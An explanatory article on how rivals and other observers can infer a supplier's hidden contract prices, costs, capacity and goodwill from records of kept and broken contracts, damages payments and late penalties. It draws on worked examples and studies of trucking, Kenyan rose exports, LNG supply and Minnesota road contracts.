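# Inferring prices and capacities from records of honored and breached contracts

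## What is in a contract performance record, and what might a rival learn from it?

A contract performance record shows whether, when and how fully a supplier carried out a contract. Governments keep such records on their contractors, freight brokers on truckers, and many online platforms on sellers. The record often leaves out the terms of the deal, so a reader can learn that one trucker delivered on 14 March and another never turned up, but not what either job paid.

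A contract performance record can reveal a price even when it leaves the price out. A supplier that breaks a promise has usually found something better to do or run out of the means to keep it, while one that keeps a promise has passed up whatever else was on offer. An observer, meaning anyone who reads the records without being a party to the contract, can use the outcome to narrow down the price or the supplier's capacity if they know roughly what else was on offer. The observer with the most to gain is typically a rival supplier.

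### The fields

A fairly full record has seven fields. Here is a made-up entry for a contract that went wrong:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Supplier | Supplier A |
| Buyer | Buyer 1 |
| Completion flag | No |
| Quantity delivered | 0 of 10 units |
| Payment on breach | 200 |
| Dates | Signed 2 March, due 14 March, cancelled 12 March |
| Stated reason | Scheduling conflict |

The completion flag records whether the supplier kept the contract, as a yes or no. A "no" means breach, which is any failure to deliver the promised goods or service in full and on time, whatever the reason. For example, the flag is "no" whether the supplier's lorry got stuck in snow or the supplier sent it to a better-paying customer.

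Real records can be much longer. The US government rates its contractors in the Contractor Performance Assessment Reporting System (CPARS). CPARS (2025) lists the database's fields, which include the supplier's name and a twelve-character identifier, the buying office, the contract's total value, the signing date, the scheduled and actual completion dates and the percentage of the work finished. A termination field takes one of four values: none, default, cause or convenience (the government ended the contract for its own reasons). Officials also grade quality and schedule on a five-step scale from unsatisfactory to exceptional, and can write up to 24,000 characters of comment on each.

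A rival contractor sees very little of this. Under the Federal Acquisition Regulation's *Subpart 42.15*, which governs the database, only government staff and the evaluated contractor may read an evaluation while officials can still use it to choose suppliers. One stated reason for this restriction is that disclosure could harm the contractor's "competitive position". However, a contracting officer who issues a final termination for default or cause must report it within three calendar days, and the report becomes public unless a disclosure exemption covers it. Rivals can therefore see which contractors had contracts terminated for default or cause, which is close to a bare completion flag.

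Private records differ again. Harris and Nguyen (2023), in *Long-Term Relationships in the US Truckload Freight Industry*, worked with data from software that shippers use to manage their truckers. A shipper ranks several carriers for each route and offers every load to the first on the list, then to the next if the first refuses, and so on. The software logs each offer and each answer. In one anonymised example the four carriers on a single route had agreed rates between $1,095 and $1,450 a load. The shipper knows those rates. A rival carrier who got hold of only the column of acceptances and refusals would have to infer them. (A refusal in that trade breaks no legal duty, since the contract fixes the rate and does not oblige the carrier to take any particular load. It is still a failure that shippers count.)

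### Why buyers keep records

Buyers want to know whom to trust, and a supplier's history is the easiest evidence to get. The Federal Acquisition Regulation treats a contractor's past conduct as relevant to future awards, including whether it kept to schedules, controlled costs and cooperated with the customer. Officials look back three years, or six for construction contractors, architects and engineers.

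Performance records also give suppliers a reason to honor their contracts. *Pricing the Right to Renege in Search Markets* (Faltings, 2025) describes a US trucking brokerage that auctions shipments to carriers and lets them cancel after confirming, without a fee. The broker picks winners on their bid plus a quality score that includes past cancellations, so a carrier that cancels today may lose jobs later. Goodwill, the value to a supplier of keeping a relationship in good order, complicates every inference from a broken promise because a supplier may keep an unprofitable contract to protect it.

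### Why firms guard prices and capacities

A contract performance record usually omits four numbers that a rival would like to have: the contract price per unit, the supplier's cost, its capacity (the most it can deliver in a given period) and its utilisation (the share of that capacity in use). The European Commission, in its 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors, treats pricing information as generally sensitive and lists costs, capacity, production and quantities among the other information that firms in a competitive market would not want to share with each other.

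The obvious danger is that a rival will undercut the contractor. This danger was central to two American disputes over the aerospace firm McDonnell Douglas. In one, a court blocked the release of the unit prices that the firm charged NASA for launches. According to Route Fifty's *Federal Contract Law* (1999), the court was persuaded that commercial customers could use the prices to bargain the firm down and that competitors could use them to underbid it.

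The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, decided the other case in 2004. The Air Force had awarded McDonnell Douglas a contract in June 1998 for a base year and eight option years, and in July a competitor, Lockheed, requested a copy under the freedom of information law. McDonnell Douglas agreed to release the bottom-line price for the base year but objected to releasing the prices for the option years and for certain line items. It won on the option years because the court held that release would make it significantly more likely that rivals would "underbid it" if the Air Force put the work out to tender again. Mondaq's *Reverse FOIA Shifting the Burden Under Exemption 4* quotes the passage. The US Supreme Court abandoned the legal test behind these rulings in 2019, but that does not weaken the account of how a rival uses a price.

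A supplier with idle machines will probably bid low to fill them, and one that is fully booked may not bid at all. A rival bidder that can tell how much spare capacity the supplier has knows how far it needs to cut its own bid.

The second danger is collusion, which raises prices for buyers, whereas undercutting lowers them. When firms try to keep prices high together, each can profit by quietly selling a little cheaper than the rest. Good information about one another solves this problem for them. The European Commission's guidelines explain that a transparent enough market lets colluding firms see who has deviated, and so when to retaliate and against whom, and that past data can serve this purpose as well as current data.

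Records that omit prices can still reveal them. Baziliauskas, Sanderson and Yatchew (2011), in *Electricity Market Data Transparency*, a report for the body that monitors Alberta's power market, point out that firms can often infer a rival's price from changes in its sales. They add that openness alone does not cause collusion, but it becomes a risk when other conditions also hold, such as few sellers, high barriers to entry, frequent dealings among the same firms or near-identical products. They also note that small firms see less of the market than large ones do, and that public data narrows the gap. Publishing nothing is a poor default because it would deny small firms that benefit.

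Whether a firm wants to keep information from a rival therefore depends on how the rival would use it. The firm will fight in court to keep a price from a rival that would undercut it, but may be quite happy for a rival that would match the price to learn it.

### From a record to a bound

Suppose a supplier has four buyers, a contract price of 100 per unit, and the capacity to produce 50 units a week. Its contracts set agreed damages of 20, which it owes for each unit it fails to deliver. The observer sees the performance records and the spot price, which is the public price for immediate delivery of the same good, but not the contract price or the capacity.

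Suppose the supplier can sell any unit on the spot market instead of delivering it under contract. Write *p* for the contract price, *s* for the spot price and *d* for the damages. Delivering a unit brings in *p*. Breaching and selling elsewhere brings in *s* − *d*. The unit costs the same to make either way, so production cost drops out of the comparison, and a supplier that cares only about money delivers when

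*p* ≥ *s* − *d*.

With the true numbers, this supplier keeps its contracts until the spot price passes 120 and breaks them above that.

The observer can use the inequality in reverse to infer the contract price from the supplier's decisions. In the made-up entry above, the supplier paid 200 for ten undelivered units, so *d* is 20. If the spot price was 112 in some week and the supplier delivered as promised, the contract price is at least 112 − 20 = 92, since at any lower price the supplier would have done better to breach. If the spot price was 125 in another week and the supplier breached, the contract price is at most 125 − 20 = 105. The observer has then narrowed the hidden price to between 92 and 105, using the damages, two completion flags and two public prices.

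Each flag contributed a single yes or no. The figures of 112 and 125 came from the spot market, where anyone can look them up, as is typical. A rival can learn almost nothing about *p* from a completion flag unless a public price accompanies it.

A rival can infer some bounds without a theory of what the supplier wanted. If the four buyers' records show deliveries of 14, 12, 11 and 10 units in the same week, the supplier's capacity is at least 47 units a week, provided it was not selling from stock.

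For prices and costs, though, the theory matters a great deal. If the supplier instead has no other customer, breaching means leaving the unit unmade. With *c* as the cost of making it, delivering yields *p* − *c* and breaching yields −*d*, so a breach implies that *c* is at least *p* + *d*. The same "no" in the record now gives a lower bound on the supplier's cost relative to its price, whereas in the earlier case it gave an upper bound on the price and no information about cost. An observer who misjudges what the supplier would have done instead of delivering will therefore infer the wrong bound.

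### Exact values and ranges

That example gave the damages exactly, because the payment and the quantity together gave an equation with one unknown, but it gave only a range for the price. Econometricians say that data and assumptions "identify" a number when they determine its exact value, and for a long time most econometricians looked for exact values. Molinari (2020), in *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification*, surveys methods that give ranges instead, and traces early bounds based on economic reasoning to a 1944 study of firms' production.

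The aim in that work is to find every value that could have produced the same data under the stated assumptions. In the example, this is the whole interval from 92 to 105, and the data from those two weeks give no reason to favour 100 over 94. An observer who used only the kept contract would correctly conclude that the price is at least 92, but could not set an upper limit. Molinari calls such a result an outer region, meaning that it contains all the values that fit, along with others that the data could have excluded.

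The width of the range depends on what the observer is willing to assume, and Molinari advises showing how the answer changes as each assumption is added. Suppose, for example, that a breach may also cost the supplier up to 10 per unit in lost future business. The delivery at a spot price of 112 is then weaker evidence, since the supplier might have delivered at a loss to keep its customer, and the lower limit falls from 92 to 82. The upper limit stays at 105, because a supplier that breached at 125 despite the harm to its goodwill would also have breached without that harm.

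Courts have sometimes looked for evidence that a competitor could infer more than a range. The Department of Justice describes a 1982 case, *J. H. Lawrence Co. v. Smith*, in which a judge examined a breakdown of more than two thousand unit prices to see whether rivals could work out the contractor's profit or overhead. After long testimony about possible formulas, the judge found that the calculation involved too many variables and uncertainties, and concluded that the prices had to be released. In the later Air Force case, the government argued that a competitor could not reverse-engineer McDonnell Douglas's sensitive figures "with certainty". The company objected to that phrase. According to the opinion on FindLaw, the judges did not think the Air Force had demanded proof of certain harm, and they considered the right question to be whether harm was likely.

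Likelihood is the better standard, because a rival doesn't need to know that the exact price is 100 to win the customer. If it knows only that the price lies between 92 and 105, it can offer 91 and be sure of undercutting it, provided its own costs allow. It may then charge a few points less than it had to.

### Where the inference comes up

The same reasoning applies in very different trades. In freight, carriers with an agreed rate or a confirmed booking decide load by load whether to honour it or take a better offer. In road building, contractors bid for new public works while still finishing older jobs, and public files record the dates. In electricity, generators make offers to a central market, and the operator publishes prices and sometimes the output of individual plants. In meat processing, an information exchange called Agri Stats circulated data among producers. According to the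 American Action Forum, it settled a US Justice Department case alleging that the data helped them raise prices. In some digital payment networks, money travels along a chain of users and a payment fails if any link is short of funds, so others can infer something about a user's balance from the failure. AI agents that buy services from one another have begun to rate each other in public registries. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) is the first large-scale study of these ratings.

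## What does a yes-or-no record of delivery reveal about price?

The earlier example treated the supplier's choice between delivering and reselling as depending only on price and damages, then added goodwill as a correction. Including goodwill from the start lets one inequality cover most of what follows.

Keep *p* for the contract price, *s* for the spot price and *d* for the agreed damages, and add *r* for goodwill, meaning here whatever else the supplier would lose by breaching this time, chiefly future business. A breach now costs the supplier *r* as well as *d*, so it delivers when

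*s* ≤ *p* + *d* + *r*.

The right-hand side is the supplier's threshold. A delivery shows that the threshold was at least as high as that week's spot price, and a breach shows that it was lower.

If goodwill is zero and a seller delivers at a spot price of 112 but breaches at 127, then *p* + *d* lies between 112 and 127. If *d* is known to be 20, the price lies between 92 and 107, a range as wide as the gap between the two spot prices.

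In one real case where most of the terms are public, the Italian energy company Eni agreed to sell Pakistan's state importer one cargo of liquefied natural gas a month for 15 years from 2017. Eni missed its March 2022 cargo, and S&P Global (2022) reported that the government intended to charge a penalty of 30% of the cargo's price. With *d* at 0.3*p* and no goodwill, the threshold is 1.3 times the contract price. The News' *Pakistan to penalise defaulting LNG supplier* put the cost of a replacement cargo at $25.12 per million British thermal units. A rival who knew only the 1.3 multiple and the replacement cost could divide $25.12 by 1.3 and conclude that the contract price was at most $19.32.

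That ceiling is correct but well above the contract price. According to S&P Global, the contract price in those years was 12.14% of the price of a barrel of Brent crude, or $13.35 with oil at $110. Delivering would have paid better than reselling at $25.12 only if oil had cost more than $159 a barrel. BNN Bloomberg (2023) also judged that the penalty was low enough to make cancelling profitable for suppliers. However, Dawn's *Eni unable to deliver Feb LNG cargo to Pakistan, declares force majeure* carried a statement in which Eni blamed its own supplier for the earlier missed cargoes and said it had not gained from them. If so, the rival's argument for the ceiling was wrong, even though the ceiling was correct, because Eni could not have resold gas it never received.

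### When the goods cost too much to make

A supplier can also breach by not making the goods, like the supplier with no other customer in the earlier example. Once goodwill counts, it prefers this to delivering whenever its production cost *c* exceeds *p* + *d* + *r*. The threshold is the same as before, but the supplier now compares it with its own cost instead of the spot price. A supplier that can breach either way delivers only if the threshold is at least as high as both *s* and *c*.

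A delivery is much better evidence than a breach. A delivery at a spot price of 112 shows that the threshold was at least 112, whatever the goods cost to make. A breach at 127 shows only that either the spot price or the production cost exceeded the threshold. If cost was the reason, the threshold could be 140, and the observer would be wrong to infer that the contract price is at most 107.

Sometimes an earlier delivery settles the matter. Suppose the supplier that delivered at 112 breaches a month later, when the spot price is only 95. Resale cannot be the reason, because its threshold is at least 112 and the spot market was paying less than that. If the terms have not changed and the supplier had a choice, making the goods must have cost it more than 112 that week. The observer has found a floor under a rival's production cost, which is arguably worth more than the price. (The supplier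 may of course have had no choice, because it lacked the capacity to deliver.)

### How fast the range shrinks

A further record can narrow the range only if its spot price falls inside the range the observer already has. For example, a delivery at 105 does not narrow the range if the observer has already seen a delivery at 112.

The average rate of progress is easy to work out. Suppose spot prices fall evenly over a band of width *W*, independently from one contract to the next, and the supplier's threshold sits at a fraction *t* of the way up the band. After *n* contracts, the observer's range runs from the highest spot price at which the supplier delivered to the lowest at which it breached. The chance that no spot price has landed within a distance *xW* below the threshold is (1 − *x*)ⁿ. Integrating that from 0 to *t* gives the average gap below the threshold, *W*[1 − (1 − *t*)ⁿ⁺¹]/(*n*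 + 1). The same step on the other side gives *W*[1 − *t*ⁿ⁺¹]/(*n* + 1). The expected width is the sum of the two gaps:

*W*[2 − *t*ⁿ⁺¹ − (1 − *t*)ⁿ⁺¹]/(*n* + 1).

Suppose spot prices range from 90 to 150 for the supplier in the example, whose true threshold is 120. Then *W* is 60 and *t* is 0.5.

| Contracts observed | Expected width of the range |
|---|---|
| 0 | 60 |
| 1 | 45 |
| 4 | 23 |
| 9 | 12 |
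| 19 | 6 |
| 99 | 1.2 |

Nine yes-or-no delivery records narrow the range of possible prices to about a fifth of its original width. After that, doubling the number of contracts roughly halves the range. This is faster than averaging noisy measurements, where halving the error takes four times as many measurements. Records from other buyers on similar terms would narrow the range even faster.

Real spot prices reveal less than the formula assumes, because they drift. In the trucking data that Harris and Nguyen studied, spot rates stayed mostly below contract rates for two years, then rose well above them in late 2017 and early 2018. A rival watching during those two years would have seen a long run of acceptances, which put almost no upper limit on the contract rate. Such periods end abruptly. The Journal of Commerce (2026) reports that US truckload spot rates overtook contract rates in June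 2026, and that by July spot rates were $3.05 a mile and contract rates were $2.94. A few weeks of a carrier's answers from that summer probably reveal more about its contract rate than a year of answers from the slack market before it.

### When the threshold moves

The formula also assumes that the supplier has a fixed threshold. Suppose the observer finds a breach at 118 and a delivery at 124. No fixed threshold fits both, so the formula gives an empty range. Something must have varied from one contract to the next, perhaps the supplier's costs, its need for cash or the offer it had in hand, which may differ from the published average.

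The observer can then use the share of contracts that the supplier keeps at each spot price, which is the share of occasions on which its threshold was at least that high. If the supplier kept 80% of contracts at a spot price of 110, 50% at 120 and 15% at 130, its threshold lay between 110 and 120 on 30% of occasions and between 120 and 130 on 35%. The median threshold was 120, which suggests a contract price of about 100 if damages are 20, there is no goodwill, and the disturbances raise the threshold as often as they lower it.

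Estimating a share of 50% to within ten percentage points takes far more data, roughly a hundred contracts at similar spot prices.

The pattern is different if the threshold stays at 120 but the supplier's production cost varies from week to week. At any spot price below 120, the supplier delivers if its cost that week is below 120, so it keeps the same share of contracts at 95 as at 115. Above 120, it always prefers to resell or stay idle, so the share drops to zero. The spot price at which the share drops gives the threshold, and the constant share at lower prices gives the chance that the supplier's cost is below the threshold.

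### Refused loads in American trucking

Harris and Nguyen (2023) built a full method on that pattern in *Long-Term Relationships and the Spot Market*. They used the log from the shippers' software described earlier, covering September 2015 to August 2019. It contains about 1.19 million loads and 2.37 million offers between 54 shippers and 2,020 carriers, all for trips of at least 250 miles. They excluded brokers, who own no trucks, which left 13,171 relationships between a shipper and its first-choice carrier on a route. They took weekly spot rates for each route from DAT, which runs the main American marketplace for spot loads.

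The companion paper by Harris and Nguyen explains why shippers accept contracts that let carriers refuse loads. A shipper's loads come up irregularly, and on a given day the carrier's trucks may be in the wrong place, which would make insisting on service wasteful. But a carrier may also refuse because the spot market pays more, and the shipper cannot tell which reason applies. The shipper can, however, move a carrier that refuses too often down the list, where it receives fewer offers. Over 95% of demoted carriers did not regain first place on the route during the four years.

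A carrier that refuses a load pays no damages, so *d* is zero. The threshold is the contract rate plus whatever else the carrier gains by accepting. The carrier avoids searching and haggling for a spot load, it may like the customer's loading docks or prompt payment, and it is more likely to keep first place. Only the last benefit concerns the future, but all three enter the rule in the same way, so all three belong in *r*.

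Carriers' costs are hard to recover because the log records only "accept" or "reject", not whether a carrier that refused took a spot load or left the truck idle. If carriers chose only between a spot load and idling, recovering their costs would be easy, because the share choosing a spot load at $1.80 a mile would be the share of trips costing less than $1.80 (including the cost of finding the load). Harris and Nguyen noticed that the log gives this share at one point, when the spot rate equals a carrier's threshold. A contract load and a spot load are then worth the same to the carrier, so the share of offers it accepts must equal the share of occasions on which it would have preferred a spot load to idling.

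Suppose a carrier accepts 60% of offers until the spot rate reaches $1.80 and almost none after that. The trip then costs it less than $1.80 on 60% of occasions. Another carrier on the same route, with a better contract, might accept 70% of offers until the spot rate reaches $2.10, which gives a second point on the cost curve. This works only if the two carriers face the same spread of costs, as the model assumes. The points also tend to lie at high spot rates, so the low end of the curve is harder to estimate. The actual estimation used a bell-shaped spread of costs, fitted to relationships with at least 50 offers. It also allowed for each carrier seeing its own spot quotes, which makes acceptance fall gradually instead of suddenly as the spot rate rises.

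Harris and Nguyen next separated the cost of searching for a spot load from the cost of running the truck. Searching should be cheaper on a busy route, but a route may be busy because it is cheap to serve. To distinguish the two effects, they used predicted trade between American states, which affects how much freight needs moving but should not affect the cost of driving it. This showed how search costs change with traffic but not their overall level, so they set the level by matching running costs to an industry estimate.

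If a carrier's costs are known, its acceptances show how much it gains from a contract load, since a carrier that gains more accepts more often. Part of that gain is the future value of accepting, which can be calculated and subtracted because the log also shows how refusals raise the risk of demotion. The remainder is the sum of the contract rate, the saving on search and the carrier's other gains from that customer. The contract rate can then be subtracted too, because the log lists it for every carrier. A rival who had only the record of acceptances and refusals could get no further than the sum.

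The estimates suggest how far off the rival could be. The average contract rate was $1.82 a mile. The median saving on search was 35 cents, though this depends heavily on the borrowed industry estimate, and the median carrier's other gain was 12 cents. Adding two medians is crude, but it puts the sum about 47 cents above the rate, even before counting the risk of demotion. A rival who mistook the sum for the price would overestimate the average rate by about a quarter and would lose the customer by offering just below that figure.

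A single refusal is very weak evidence about price because costs varied so much. Their standard deviation was $1.20 a mile, more than twice that of contract rates, and the average relationship had only 33 offers. Costs were also 54 cents a mile higher in the tight market of 2017 and 2018 than in the slack one, so carriers refused more loads partly because trips had become more expensive. An observer who attributed every refusal to high spot rates would underestimate the threshold.

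Even so, the threshold is sometimes a good guide to the price. Harris and Nguyen looked separately at the carrier with the most relationships in the data. In two-thirds of them, it began to accept less often as soon as the spot rate passed the contract rate. For such a carrier, goodwill seems to add little, and a rival could guess the contract rate fairly well from the point where acceptances start to fall.

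(The shippers gained far more than the carriers, a median of $1.02 a mile compared with a spot load. Harris and Nguyen inferred this from the bidding for contracts, which a rival holding only the flags would not see either.)

### Kept promises in the Kenyan rose trade

If the observer knows the price, the same inequality gives the goodwill. Macchiavello and Morjaria (2015), in *The Value of Relationships*, applied it to Kenyan rose growers, who can sell to a foreign wholesaler at an agreed price or send their flowers to the Dutch auctions. Agreements with wholesalers are practically unenforceable because the roses perish before anyone can investigate a dispute over their condition on arrival. So *d* is zero here too, and only the hope of future business stops a grower from diverting roses to the auctions when prices there are high.

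Kenyan customs recorded the seller, buyer, quantity, price and date of every export. Macchiavello and Morjaria had four years of these records and identified 189 established relationships in them. Prices within a relationship stayed fairly steady over the year, while auction prices swung widely and predictably. For each relationship, they found the week of the season when the roses would have been worth most at auction. For about 40% of them, this was the week of Valentine's Day.

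Microeconomic Insights' *The value of international business relationships* illustrates the reasoning with a grower who sells roses to a florist for $10,000 when the auction would have paid $25,000. The grower has passed up $15,000, so the relationship must be worth at least that much to the grower. In the season before the study's main events, the average lower bound on a relationship's value to the seller was 161% of the relationship's average weekly revenue.

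A rival grower who knew the auction value and saw the delivery, but did not know the price, would learn much less, only that price and goodwill together came to at least $25,000. The price could have been $10,000 with goodwill of $15,000, or $24,000 with goodwill of $1,000.

The buyer's and seller's combined temptation to break the contract does not depend on the contract price. The buyer is tempted to take the roses and refuse to pay, which would save it $10,000 in the example, and the seller's temptation is $15,000. A higher price would increase the buyer's temptation by exactly as much as it reduced the seller's, so the total would still be $25,000. Quantities and auction prices are therefore enough to calculate a lower bound on the relationship's combined value to both sides, and this bound averaged 384% of weekly revenue.

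A floor could lie far below the true value, so Macchiavello and Morjaria tested how close it was. If two firms already trade as much as the value of their relationship can support, an unexpected 1% rise in auction prices should make them cut the quantity by 1%, to keep the temptation to breach from growing. The estimated cut was 0.94%, with a standard error of 0.37. The estimate is imprecise, but it is consistent with these firms trading at the limit, in which case the floor is close to the true value.

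This adjustment makes it harder for a rival to infer the price. Firms that shrink an order when temptation rises will rarely need to break it, and relationships in the data were no more likely to end in weeks with high auction prices. The record will therefore mostly show "yes" at the times when a "no" would have put a ceiling on the price.

The rose trade also shows that *r* can be smaller than the value of the relationship. After Kenya's disputed election in December 2007, violence kept many workers away from farms in some regions, and growers there could not supply everyone. They tended to prioritize deliveries to buyers they had dealt with for a moderate length of time, and to let down their newest and oldest customers. Macchiavello and Morjaria explain that an old customer already trusted the grower and would not read much into one missed delivery during a crisis. The grower therefore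 lost little by breaching, even though the relationship was valuable.

### Telling price from goodwill

Completion flags and spot prices identify only the sum *p* + *d* + *r*. More flags narrow the range for the sum but don't separate its parts. For the supplier with a threshold of 120 and damages of 20, suppose the observer knows only that goodwill is between 0 and 10. Nine records leave a range about 12 wide on average for the sum and about 22 wide for the price. A thousand records determine the sum almost exactly, but the price could still be anything from 90 to 100.

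As in the earlier example, goodwill loosens only the lower bound on the price. But the rival needs that bound to be sure of undercutting, and if goodwill could be large, the bound may be too low to be worth matching.

To separate the parts, the rival needs information from outside the flags. Damages are the easiest part to learn, from a standard contract or a payment made after a breach. Goodwill is harder to measure, but most of it disappears at certain moments. The companion paper by Harris and Nguyen studied carriers that had just lost the bidding for their route, and so had no first place to protect, but still had about a month left to serve. By the final week they were 17 percentage points less likely to accept a load than before the result, down from a usual rate of 71%. Comparing a carrier's threshold before and after such a date shows how much of it came from the hope of future business.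 The rival that won the route is best placed to make this comparison because it knows exactly when the loser found out.

The age of a relationship helps too. Macchiavello and Morjaria found that a relationship with 10% more past shipments was worth about 6% more. A supplier's first few orders for a new buyer probably carry little goodwill, so the threshold on those orders should lie closer to *p* + *d*. Unlike an outsider, a rival in the same trade can also judge from its own books what it would sacrifice to keep a similar customer.

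Where none of this is available, changes in the threshold may still be informative. American truckers and shippers renegotiate rates about once a year. If a carrier's threshold rises from $2.20 to $2.30 after a new contract takes effect, and nothing else has changed, its rate has gone up, though probably by less than the full 10 cents. A better rate also makes future loads more valuable, which gives the carrier more reason to protect its place. In Harris and Nguyen's model, the threshold therefore moves at least as much as the rate.

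Inferring a price cut from a lower threshold is risky because it assumes that nothing else has changed. FreightWaves' *Great expectations or paper rates?* describes research that used data including the pandemic surge in freight demand and found that a tight market pulls carriers away even from long-standing customers. One likely reason is that a contract at last year's rate is worth less to a carrier that expects high spot rates to last, so the carrier has less to lose by being dropped. A rival that sees the threshold fall in such a market may think that the carrier has cut its price, when in fact the carrier just values the customer less.

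## What do damages, refunds and late penalties reveal?

In the examples so far, a supplier that breached paid a fixed sum per unit. Many contracts and laws calculate the payment from the contract price instead. An observer who knows the rule and sees the payment can solve for the price without knowing why the supplier breached or how much it valued the customer.

American sales law has a rule of this kind for sellers that fail to deliver. It comes from the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law that nearly every US state has adopted. Under the Massachusetts Legislature's *Section 2-713*, that state's version, the seller owes the buyer the difference between the market price and the contract price, plus the buyer's incidental and consequential losses, less any expenses the buyer saved. Leaving those extras aside, a supplier that fails to deliver *q* units when the market price is *s* pays *A*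 = *q*(*s* − *p*), so the price is

*p* = *s* − *A*/*q*.

If damages equal the market price minus the contract price for each undelivered unit, a payment of 270 on ten units at a market price of 127 gives a contract price of 127 − 27 = 100. A breach at the same market price with damages fixed at 20 per unit shows at best that the contract price was below 107.

Under this rule, the observer has to use the market price on the day the buyer learned of the breach. Suppose the supplier cancels on 12 March, when the market price is 115, and the goods were due on 14 March, when it is 127. The supplier owes 15 a unit. An observer who subtracts 15 from the price on the due date will get a contract price of 112 instead of 100.

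A breach that costs the supplier nothing also tells the observer something. If the market price is 95 and the supplier pays no damages, the buyer could probably replace the goods for no more than it had agreed to pay, so the contract price is at least 95. (Or the buyer didn't bother to claim.)

### Refunds, late penalties and minimum purchases

A refund is the easiest payment to infer a price from. If the buyer paid in advance for ten units and gets 1,000 back, the contract price was 100 per unit. But if the buyer also receives market-price damages and the record gives only the total, the contract price cancels out. For example, a refund of 1,000 plus damages of 270 comes to 1,270, the market value of the ten units. At a contract price of 90, the refund would be 900 and the damages 370, for the same total.

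Late penalties are often a percentage of the contract's value. Suppose the rate is 0.5% a week, and a supplier pays a penalty of 30 for delivering 30 units two weeks late. The penalty is 1% of the value of the 30 units, or 0.3*p*, where *p* is the price per unit, so *p* is 30/0.3 = 100.

Under a minimum-purchase or "take-or-pay" contract, the buyer promises to pay for a certain quantity whether or not it takes the goods. If the minimum is 50 units a month and the buyer takes 40 and pays 1,000 for the shortfall, the price is 100 per unit. A rival who doesn't know the minimum can work it out from a second month. If the buyer then takes 35 units and pays 1,500 for the shortfall, the five extra missing units cost it 500, or 100 each. The 1,000 in the first month therefore covered ten units, so the minimum is 50. Some contracts charge only part of the price for each missing unit, and then the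 rival needs to know that fraction to work out the price.

If a buyer breaches and the contract sets no payment, Public.Law's *N.Y. Uniform Commercial Code Law Section 2-708* gives the seller the contract price minus the market price. If that would leave the seller worse off than a completed sale, it can claim its lost profit instead, including reasonable overhead. A lost-profit payment could be more useful to a rival than the price itself. If the seller receives 300 for ten refused units, it expected to earn 30 on each after the costs that depend on making it. With a price of 100, those costs are 70, so a rival knows roughly how far the seller could cut its price before a sale stopped being worthwhile.

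### The flag or the amount

Market-price damages make the payment informative but remove most of the information from the completion flag. A supplier that breaches and resells at the spot price *s* must pay *s* − *p* in damages, which leaves it with the contract price *p*, the same amount the buyer would have paid. Because reselling gains it nothing, a supplier with any goodwill to lose will deliver at every spot price.

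The table compares the two kinds of damages for a supplier that has very little goodwill and ten units to deliver when the spot price is 125.

| Contract price | Delivers under fixed damages of 20? | Payment | Delivers under market-price damages? | Payment if it fails to deliver anyway |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | No | 200 | Yes | 350 |
| 100 | No | 200 | Yes | 250 |
| 110 | Yes | None | Yes | 150 |

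Under fixed damages, the flag separates a price of 110 from the two lower prices, but the payment is 200 for both lower prices. Under market-price damages, the flag is always "yes", but the payment would differ across all three prices.

An observer can learn from a damages payment only after a breach, and market-price damages remove one of the main reasons to breach. The remaining breaches will mostly come from broken machines, failed deliveries from the supplier's own suppliers, and disputes. A rival can learn little about price from these breaches until a payment is made.

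Percentage penalties are arguably the worst kind for a supplier that wants to hide its contract price, because it may still breach when spot prices are high, and the penalty it then pays is proportional to that contract price. Under the 30% penalty in Eni's gas contract with Pakistan, for example, a rival who saw a payment of about $4 per million British thermal units could have calculated the true price of about $13.35, whereas the missed cargo alone gave only an upper limit far above it.

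### When the payment departs from the formula

The calculations above assume that the supplier paid exactly what the rule required, but many disputes end in a negotiated settlement. If buyers in a trade usually accept between 60% and 100% of what they claim, a payment of 270 suggests a claim between 270 and 450. At a market price of 127, the contract price could then be anything from 82 to 100.

The extras allowed under the American rule can also distort the inferred contract price. If the 270 includes 50 for the buyer's emergency transport, the price difference accounts for only 220, and the contract price is 105. Consequential losses, such as the cost of a factory standing idle for lack of parts, can far exceed the value of the goods. A payment of 1,500 on the same ten units would imply a contract price of −23, so the observer would know that the payment covered more than the price difference.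 A smaller extra could easily go unnoticed.

Prices inferred from late penalties are especially sensitive to small extra charges because the observer divides the penalty by a small percentage. Adding a storage charge of 5 to the late penalty of 30 raises the inferred price from 100 to 117. Adding the same 5 to a market-price payment of 270 changes the inferred price by only half a unit.

Caps can also mislead. Suppose the late penalty is 0.5% of the contract's value per week, up to a maximum of 5%, and the supplier delivers 30 units 15 weeks late. It pays the maximum, 150, from which an observer who knows about the cap can infer the correct price of 100 a unit. An observer who doesn't will assume that 150 is 15 weeks of penalties, or 7.5% of the contract's value, and infer a price of about 67. Less can be inferred when the cap is a fixed sum. If market-price damages can't exceed 20 a unit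 and the supplier pays 20, the observer learns only that the contract price is at least 20 below the market price.

If one payment settles several claims at once, the observer has one equation and several unknown prices. If the contract price was the same throughout, the observer can still work it out. For example, a payment of 450 for ten units undelivered when the market price was 127 and ten more when it was 118 gives a contract price of 100. If the contract prices differed, the payment gives only their average.

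### Late roads in Minnesota

Late penalties can also reveal costs. A road builder that has fallen behind can catch up by paying for overtime and night work, and each day it saves this way costs more than the last. It stops when saving another day would cost more than a day's penalty. If the penalty is $1,000 a day and the builder finishes six days late, finishing one day sooner would have cost at least $1,000, and finishing one day later would have saved at most $1,000. Its marginal cost of saving a day is therefore about $1,000 at that pace.

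A builder that finishes exactly on the deadline reveals less, because it avoids the penalty but earns nothing for finishing earlier. Its marginal cost could be anything between zero and $1,000.

Lewis and Bajari (2011), in *Moral Hazard, Incentive Contracts and Risk*, applied this reasoning to 466 contracts for bridge repair, construction and resurfacing that Minnesota's transportation department awarded between 1996 and 2005. A typical contract was worth about $1.2 million and took 37 working days. The state's engineers kept daily diaries of weather, delays, and the crews' planned and actual hours. They generally did not count a day against the deadline if bad weather stopped work.

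The builders finished early on 55% of the contracts, late on 34% and exactly on the deadline on 11%. The cluster on the deadline suggests that the penalties changed their behaviour. Crews also worked longer hours on the contracts that finished exactly on time, and those contracts had larger penalties relative to their length. Lewis and Bajari estimated that doubling the penalty on an average contract would make it about 20% less likely to finish late. They couldn't rule out that builders were partly protecting their reputations, in which case they would have mistaken goodwill for cost, but they doubted it because federal rules leave officials little room to choose contractors on anything but cost or quality.

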